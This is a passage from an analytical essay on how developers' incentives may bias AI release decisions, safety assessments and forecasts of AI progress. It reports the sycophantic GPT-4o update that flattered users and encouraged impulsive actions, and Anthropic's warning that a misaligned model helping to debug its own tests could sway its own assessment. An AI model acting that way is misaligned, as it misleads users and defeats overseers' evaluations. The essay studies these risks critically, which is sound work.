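METR (2026) wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. The evidence from public use was not available before the release.

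Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it had agreed that METR could say publicly that a review was under way. It did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text. But if a developer can block a critical review, readers cannot know whether the reviews they see are typical. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information. In a later report on several companies, METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control".

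METR's review shows that Anthropic used a procedure open to bias, and that several of its features could make the model look less capable than it was, but it does not show that bias changed anyone's answer. The five employees may have misread the question, as Anthropic said, and the other 11 may have been right from the start. Anthropic could have tested whether the wording mattered by randomly giving half of a larger group a neutral version of the question. Someone outside the company could also have interviewed all 16 without knowing their original answers, to check whether the follow-ups mattered.

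The staff may even have overrated the model. After its first productivity trial, METR doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work. Anthropic's employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had made them between 30 and 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent. If these estimates were too high, the survey would have made the model look more dangerous than it was.

### How much depended on the answer

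The survey mattered less to the release than it might appear, because Anthropic's policy required two safeguards for a model that crossed this threshold, and Opus 4.6 already had the first, a certain level of security. The second was a written argument identifying the main risks from a model that pursues harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every stronger frontier model because it did not want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for the next model, Opus 4.6, on 10 February, within days of that model's release. The report put the risk from Opus 4.6's own harmful actions at "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, though it found parts of the argument weak and said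 it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

If the survey had returned a "yes", Anthropic might have had to delay the release until the argument was ready, but nothing suggests that it would have had to cancel it. The company therefore had less to gain from a reassuring answer than if a "yes" had meant withholding the model. This is good evidence that Anthropic saw the weakness of its method and tried to limit the damage. But the promise covered only the safeguards that its policy required. When the company rated the risk from automated research in its Risk Report, it used the same subjective survey again.

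Anthropic's language also became more confident between the two documents. In the system card, it placed the model in a "gray zone" at an unclear distance from the threshold and said that near-future models would probably cross it. In the summary of the Risk Report, it called the model "far from" fully automating research in important fields. The two statements are compatible, because automating a whole field is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. METR objected that the harder standard is the wrong one for ruling out danger. AI that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, while people chose the direction, could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

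### Testing under time pressure

In the system card, Anthropic also disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software used to test it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that teams with tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand, and that a badly behaved model could influence its own assessment. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

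This does not show that Anthropic shortened or skipped any tests. The company called the safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 its most comprehensive so far, though a company can run more tests and still spend less time thinking about each one. Competition could explain the hurry without any bias, but it could also create bias, because time pressure strengthens the affect heuristic.

### Later assessments

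Anthropic used a staff survey for Opus 4.5 and again for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The second time, it had more evidence to go with the survey, including examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research staff, results from external testers and a measure of how fast its models' general capability was rising.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that system card, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than before. The capability measure had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as its earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to human research rather than to AI speeding up its work. That explanation may well be right, but it also allowed the company to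 say the threshold was still some way off. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that there was almost no public information about how Anthropic had carried out the survey, even though it was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was accelerating research.

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently because its best tests had stopped being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. This increase suggests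 that the company did not always read the evidence in its own favour.

Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Six months earlier, with a weaker model, the median respondent to its survey had claimed to be twice as productive. Bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish, could explain the difference. The company's lower figure makes the model look less dangerous, but it may also be more accurate.

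External checks remained optional. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The chatbot also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could have affected many of them.

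OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release a model update. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

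OpenAI gave the most weight to how users reacted to the update, which was the evidence least able to reveal its sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering update could do well with users because of its flaw, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had also begun training the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, so it was relying partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge the result.

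Suppose one update in ten is too flattering. Users like 95 per cent of the flattering updates and 80 per cent of the others, while testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the flattering ones and 20 per cent of the others. If users like an update, the chance that it is too flattering rises from 10 to 12 per cent. If the testers are also uneasy, it rises to 28 per cent. The testers' vague unease is much better evidence of flattery than the users' approval, though OpenAI could count only the approval precisely.

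The testers' warning may look clearer now than it did then. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers usually felt uneasy about those too, ignoring their warning was more reasonable than it seems.

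OpenAI's account also does not show that the wish to release caused the mistake. A company with no commercial interest might still trust numbers over a feeling that nobody could explain. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they could miss flattery that harmed ordinary users even if nobody was eager to release. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such feelings, even when the user tests look good.

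Both companies relied on the evidence that favoured release. Anthropic used staff impressions when its automated tests could no longer rule out a danger, while OpenAI went by its tests and user feedback when staff impressions were bad. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but each company also had a respectable reason for its choice, and these are only two decisions. They are well known partly because one went wrong and the other had an external reviewer. A fair test would need to cover every release decision at several companies, including decisions to wait because the evidence conflicted.

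### A developer that delayed

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to raise its standards for aligning the model and protecting it from theft before pretraining began. By contrast, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that a pause at OpenAI earlier in the year came after a security breach.

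Anthropic judged that its safety work was not yet good enough, and acted on that judgement when it could have kept quiet. This is evidence against the idea that developers always persuade themselves they are ready. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the company lost by delaying.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how long the pause postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

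Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. A six-week delay can cost a company six weeks of sales from its next model but barely postpone the most dangerous systems, which are further off. Postponing dangerous capabilities was not the stated purpose of the delay either. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, the delay is useful even if later models arrive on the same date.

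In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland reports that, if the company did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the wait his company adopted. The race model can explain this difference without assuming any bias, since a law would make rivals wait too.

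Outsiders cannot easily check whether the six-week delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Answering that would require the company's earlier schedule. After a previous temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

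The delay may also have been good for business. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if investors reward a developer for looking careful, caution, like haste, can serve its interests. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Amodei's concerns were not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

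Neither the delay nor the system cards tested Anthropic's most important belief. In its February Risk Report, the company concluded that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business allows it to do useful things. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Anthropic's staff have more reason to want Amodei to be right than to want any particular test result, and nobody can yet check his belief against the outcome.

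## The record of forecasts about AI progress and its effects

Many predictions about AI can now be checked against what happened. If having a stake in AI makes people overrate it, the heads of AI companies should have predicted far more progress than occurred, and people with less to gain should have been more accurate.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found almost the reverse. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by the public, AI researchers, company leaders, himself and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they promised something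 within six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

The forecasts he checked include some from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. The revenue figures are annualised, which means that recent sales are scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
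| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

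Todd forecast that AI would score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. Most people had expected less of AI on the benchmark than he did.

Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to check and did not use a common scoring rule. He also had a reason to like the result, because critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030. More seriously, the forecasts were not independent. Better models raise scores in mathematics and programming together, so several misses may be one surprise counted several times, and someone who predicts rapid progress every year will look skilled in the years when it happens.

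Forecasts of AI progress have been accurate on some benchmarks and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40 per cent at the end of 2025. The actual result was 40.7 per cent. The same respondents' forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

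*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, though it underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. Both work for the AI Futures Project, which warns about the dangers of AI and does not sell it, so people can overestimate the speed of AI progress without a commercial motive.

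### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd blames his errors on two mistakes of inference. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the old trend leads to a score of 20 per cent and the new one to 60 per cent, a forecaster who thinks them equally likely can reasonably forecast 40 per cent, but will be 20 points too low if the new trend continues.

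His second mistake was to expect scores to rise by a fixed amount at each step when they were multiplying. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 per cent and keeps doubling, it will reach 32 per cent in three more steps, but someone who adds 2 points each time will expect 10 per cent.

People may also have motives to forecast too little AI progress. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had made one influential forecast too cautious, but admitted that this was hard to test. Superforecasters also have a professional interest, because AI may take over their work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with them on a forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the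 test compared new AI models with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, although the company had a reason to make it.

### Checking against the forecasting panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four questions about AI, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

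This supports Todd's ranking of those two groups. But in the same tournament both groups expected too much of green technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

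The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. If people who work on a technology are usually optimistic about it, they will look well informed whenever it does well, so AI's recent success can't show whether its experts are well informed or biased. Six questions are also too few to establish whether experts are generally optimistic.

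The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, and in which Todd made his FrontierMath forecast. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question concerned the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

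Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer. They used a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Unbiased forecasters should revise upwards about as much as downwards, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. One upward revision is weak evidence of bias, but several in a row would suggest that these forecasters underestimate AI's impact.

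Neither this panel nor Todd's article has tested company leaders' boldest claims. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100, and named 2050 as the likely date if it did. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical in 2022, named 2047.

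### Test scores, sales and jobs

Forecasters most underestimated AI's performance on tests and hard problems, especially in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. But AI seems to have solved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

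Forecasts of adoption and revenue were also too low, but by less. Todd's own forecast that leading developers would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. Revenue is a poor check on optimism because it measures what customers paid, not what they gained. If buyers overrate AI, they will buy more of it, and an investor who predicted high sales will look perceptive.

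The cautious forecasters have been right so far about AI's wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or national output by now, and it has not. This is consistent with the evidence that AI multiplied programmers' lines of code but raised their number of finished releases much less. An executive could correctly predict a model's test scores and still be wrong to promise that it would replace a department.

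### Predictions that came too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were wrong, and that AI has raised productivity without eliminating jobs. Hinton had extrapolated too far from one task, reading scans, to a whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a hospital may still need them even if software reads scans better than they do.

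Predictions about driverless cars failed for another reason, because the technology itself took longer than predicted. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. The service has since spread to other cities, but most people still cannot hail a driverless taxi where they live. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, with an employee in each.

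Brin and Musk both had a product to promote, but academics made similar mistakes long before there was a large market for AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several:

- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39.
- In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. They still cannot.
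- In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. No such machine existed by 1978.

A list of failures cannot show how often predictions fail, or whether optimists fail more often than sceptics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is slightly more useful, because it also records successes. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. One of the four was Hinton's. In the others, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The prediction marked as successful was that of an Olympiad gold medal.

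Todd concluded that leaders were only a little too optimistic, but this record looks much worse. That is partly because the ledger focuses on the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also counts any late result as a miss, even if it comes soon afterwards. If a chief executive promises a capability in six months and it takes 12, the ledger records a failure where Todd sees a small error. That six-month delay could be very expensive for a customer who had already dismissed staff in expectation of the new system.

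### Is AI always due within the forecaster's lifetime?

Some people have suspected that forecasters predict AI will arrive just early enough for them to benefit from it, an idea known as the Maes–Garreau law. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They compared each date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law held, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths.

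Under the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. A forecaster who can expect to live another 50 years might predict AI in 45 years, and one who can expect to live another 20 might predict it in 15. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. The most common predictions, among experts and non-experts alike, placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If both forecasters say 20 years, as those in the study tended to, their life expectancy probably doesn't determine the date they choose.

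This result does not rule out wishful thinking, since a date 20 years away still falls within most forecasters' lifetimes. Such a date is also close enough to interest a funder and far enough off that few people will remember the prediction if it fails. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because someone who thinks AI is centuries away has little reason to publish a date. Whatever the cause, Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

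### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the company's responding staff and 39 per cent of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

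*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 employees answered an internal poll in August 2026, and that 10,980 adults answered most of the same questions through an opt-in online panel. Anthropic used an economic model to work out what each person's answers implied for growth in American output in 2030. The median was 17.1 per cent for employees and 5.4 per cent for the public.

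Staff may be better informed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. People who see this could reasonably expect faster change than people who use a chatbot once a week. But the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so any advantage staff had would have to be in knowing how fast it was improving. Staff also reported larger time savings, although METR's first trial is a reason not to treat such impressions as measurements. Of those surveyed, 59 per cent of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of US adults who used AI at work.

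A second explanation is self-selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to apply to Anthropic. If 39 per cent of potential recruits expected a Nobel-level discovery, they would have to be about 16 times as likely as the others to end up at the company for self-selection alone to produce a figure of 91 per cent. That ratio is large, but Anthropic recruits mainly from groups that probably already expected more of AI.

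The third explanation is self-interest. Staff who own shares gain if AI succeeds, and expecting great discoveries makes their work feel important. But people who wanted to believe in AI's benefits might be expected to play down its costs, and the staff did not do so for unemployment. Those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found a very similar link among the public.

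Anthropic could separate the three explanations by surveying job applicants when they apply and again a year later, including those it rejected. If the successful applicants were already far more optimistic than the public when they applied, selection would explain much of the gap. If the people it hired became more optimistic and the people it rejected did not, the cause would be either inside information or a new stake in the company. Former employees who had sold their shares could help distinguish the two.

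A later result fits the information explanation. When the pollsters repeated the survey in late September, the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44 per cent. AI had apparently solved the Millennium Prize problem that month, though the timing may be a coincidence. If the public keeps moving towards the staff's view as new results appear, that view was probably based on real information.

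The staff's prediction of a great discovery deserves more trust than their prediction of 17.1 per cent growth. The first is about what AI can do, which optimists have recently predicted well. The second is several times America's usual growth rate and depends on AI changing the whole economy, which optimists have more often predicted too early.

### Judging ability and judging danger

A developer who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do can still misjudge how dangerous it will be. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of threats to humanity's survival were all close to zero, so their accuracy was no guide to who was right about the risks.

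Estimating a model's risk takes more than forecasting its abilities. Suppose two developers each correctly give their next model a 90 per cent chance of being able to break into a power company's computers. The first thinks criminals would have a 1 per cent chance of getting past such a model's safeguards and using it to cause a blackout, and the second thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Their overall estimates of the chance of such a blackout are therefore 0.9 and 18 per cent. The first developer may release its model while the second may hold back its own, even though they forecast ability equally well.

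Forecasts of disaster are harder to check than forecasts of ability, because disasters are rare while new test scores arrive every few weeks. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of five safe releases in a row would still be 59 per cent. If the true risk were 1 per cent, it would be 95 per cent. Five safe releases should therefore shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6. A developer who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should still give the higher one a 38 per cent chance.

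Forecasts of AI ability matter for safety because people who expect slow progress may prepare too late. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI and epidemics. They judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one of the critical levels of ability until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. A government that relied on their forecast and planned to start testing for that ability in 2030 would have been about five years late.

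## Tests of methods for reducing these biases

If a bias leads people to release AI too early, reducing it should change their decisions. A method's success is therefore evidence that the bias contributes to early release, provided that the method works by reducing that bias. But almost any exercise that makes people think for longer might improve a decision, so the most informative trials compare a method with another way of encouraging careful thought. None of the trials described here involved a decision to release an AI system.

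### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases come from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current belief. In one experiment, people judged research on the death penalty. The researchers told some of them to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In the other, people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Across both experiments, with 150 participants, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair and unbiased did.

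If people had known they were favouring one side, the appeal to fairness should have worked about as well, so the result suggests that they were trying to be fair and did not see where they were going wrong. When a model fails a safety test and someone proposes rerunning it, a product team could apply the method by asking whether anyone would have proposed a rerun if the model had passed. The question takes a few minutes and would delay a release only if the answer revealed a problem.

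### Training people to notice bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two kinds of one-off training. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. Others spent about an hour on a detective game with practice problems and feedback on how biased their own answers had been. The first experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and the second covered three more. Bias scores fell by these amounts:

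| When participants took the test | After the game | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, immediately | 46% | 19% |
| First experiment, 8 weeks later | 35% | 20% |
| Second experiment, immediately | 32% | 26% |
| Second experiment, 12 weeks later | 24% | 19% |

Immediately after training, people who watched the video were better at recognising biases than those who played the game, but they showed more bias in their own answers. Practice and feedback therefore seem to reduce bias more than learning definitions does. Everyone in the experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice.

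A later study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), used the same detective game and a decision much closer to a product release. In it, 290 business students worked on a case modelled on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after taking off in cold weather. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw at a large cost. In the cold, engine failure was almost certain, but students could see this only by comparing a graph of past failures with a graph of races without failures.

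Of the students who had not yet had the training, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had. Sellier and colleagues first reported this as a 29 per cent reduction, but their abstract now gives the correct figure of 19 per cent. The students' written reasons suggest that the trained group did better because they looked harder for evidence against racing.

Students had picked their own training dates, so those who trained early might have been better decision-makers anyway. But the difference was at least as large among the 94 students who trained up to three days before or after the case. In this group, 48 per cent of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 73 per cent of those who had not yet trained.

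This is fairly good evidence that confirmation bias contributes to bad launch decisions. It is weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because the students had no money or reputation at stake in the race. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The training took 80 to 100 minutes, so a developer could train its whole release team without delaying a launch.

There is little other evidence that such training carries over to new situations. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet searched for studies that had adequately tested whether the benefits of training last at least two weeks or extend to different tasks. They found 12, only one of which tested different tasks.

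### Starting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting bases estimates for a project on the results of similar projects instead of the team's own view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has promoted it as a way to correct cost and time estimates that are too low. Roy-Stang and Davies describe three steps: find past projects that resemble the new one, form a distribution from the results of at least five of them, and base the estimate on that distribution, for example by using its median.

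The same approach can correct an estimate of a project's chance of success. Suppose a firm is considering a $1 million AI project that will return $1.5 million if it goes as planned and $0.6 million if it does not. The team puts the chance of success at 80 per cent, which makes the average return $1.32 million. But in IBM's survey, chief executives said 25 per cent of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. At that rate, the average return is $0.825 million, and the firm should expect to lose $175,000.

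The project breaks even at a 44 per cent chance of success. The firm should therefore ask the team why it thinks its project is so much more likely to succeed than the usual one. There may be a good answer, since IBM's figure covers several years in which AI was improving quickly. But the choice of comparison leaves room for motivated reasoning, because a keen team can easily find five successful projects that look like its own. Someone outside the team should choose the comparison projects, ideally before seeing the team's estimate.

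A reference class is least useful for the most advanced models, which have few precedents. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that even a representative set of past systems can mislead, because an exceptionally capable system may do far more good or harm than the rest.

If this method worked, it would also be unclear which problem it had solved, because Flyvbjerg meant it to curb deliberate misrepresentation as well as honest optimism, and it would correct for optimist selection too. The method causes only a short delay if a firm has kept records of its earlier projects. Otherwise, someone must collect records from other firms, which may not want to discuss their failures.

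### Forecasts with scores

Forecasters can also learn from having their predictions scored. One common method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. An engineer who gives a model a 90 per cent chance of passing an outside security test receives a penalty of 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. If such models pass 60 per cent of the time, the engineer's overconfidence will raise the average penalty to 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a colleague who says 60 per cent.

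Roy-Stang and Davies cite an experiment in which people received feedback on their calibration and an explanation of overconfidence. Their later answers were less overconfident but still far from well calibrated. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. An AI developer's staff would therefore probably need practice on forecasts about AI.

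Scoring staff forecasts does not have to delay a release, because staff can write them down while testing continues. But distinguishing forecasting skill from luck takes dozens of results, and serious accidents are too rare to provide that many.

### What AI organisations could adopt

Roy-Stang and Davies recommend many remedies to AI developers and policymakers. Most of their evidence comes from laboratories and other fields:

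| Remedy | Bias it should reduce | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the reasons for a decision and reread them once the result is known | Hindsight bias (believing afterwards that the result was obvious) | Reduced the bias in a laboratory |
| List reasons why the first figure mentioned may be irrelevant | Anchoring (staying too close to that figure) | Reduced the bias in an experiment, whereas simply knowing about it did not |
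| Pay for accurate answers, or let people consult colleagues | Overrating the chance that several things will all happen | Payment cut errors on one puzzle from 58% to 33% |
| Have people record their own view before hearing anyone else's | Herding | No direct test, though a warning about herding had failed in a study of financial decisions |
| Teach people how to test for cause and effect | Illusion of control | Training had helped elsewhere, but even scientists remain prone to the illusion |

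They also suggest asking people with no personal involvement to evaluate a project before launch, and excluding anyone with a conflict of interest from the decision. None of these remedies has been tested in AI organisations, and Roy-Stang and Davies call for field trials there. A developer with many product teams could run one by randomly choosing half the teams to adopt a remedy, then comparing how many serious flaws each half missed. The developer should also count the harmless products each half held back, since a remedy that merely made teams more cautious would reduce missed flaws without improving their judgement.

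### Arguing that a system is safe

Developers of aircraft software, cars and other dangerous technology often have to show that their work is safe enough to use. One way is to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The writers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and the whole argument fails if any necessary part does.

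In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call building a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", because the developer sets out to show that its system is safe. For example, a team might test a model's hacking skills on an unusually hard task and treat the model's failure as evidence that it is safe.

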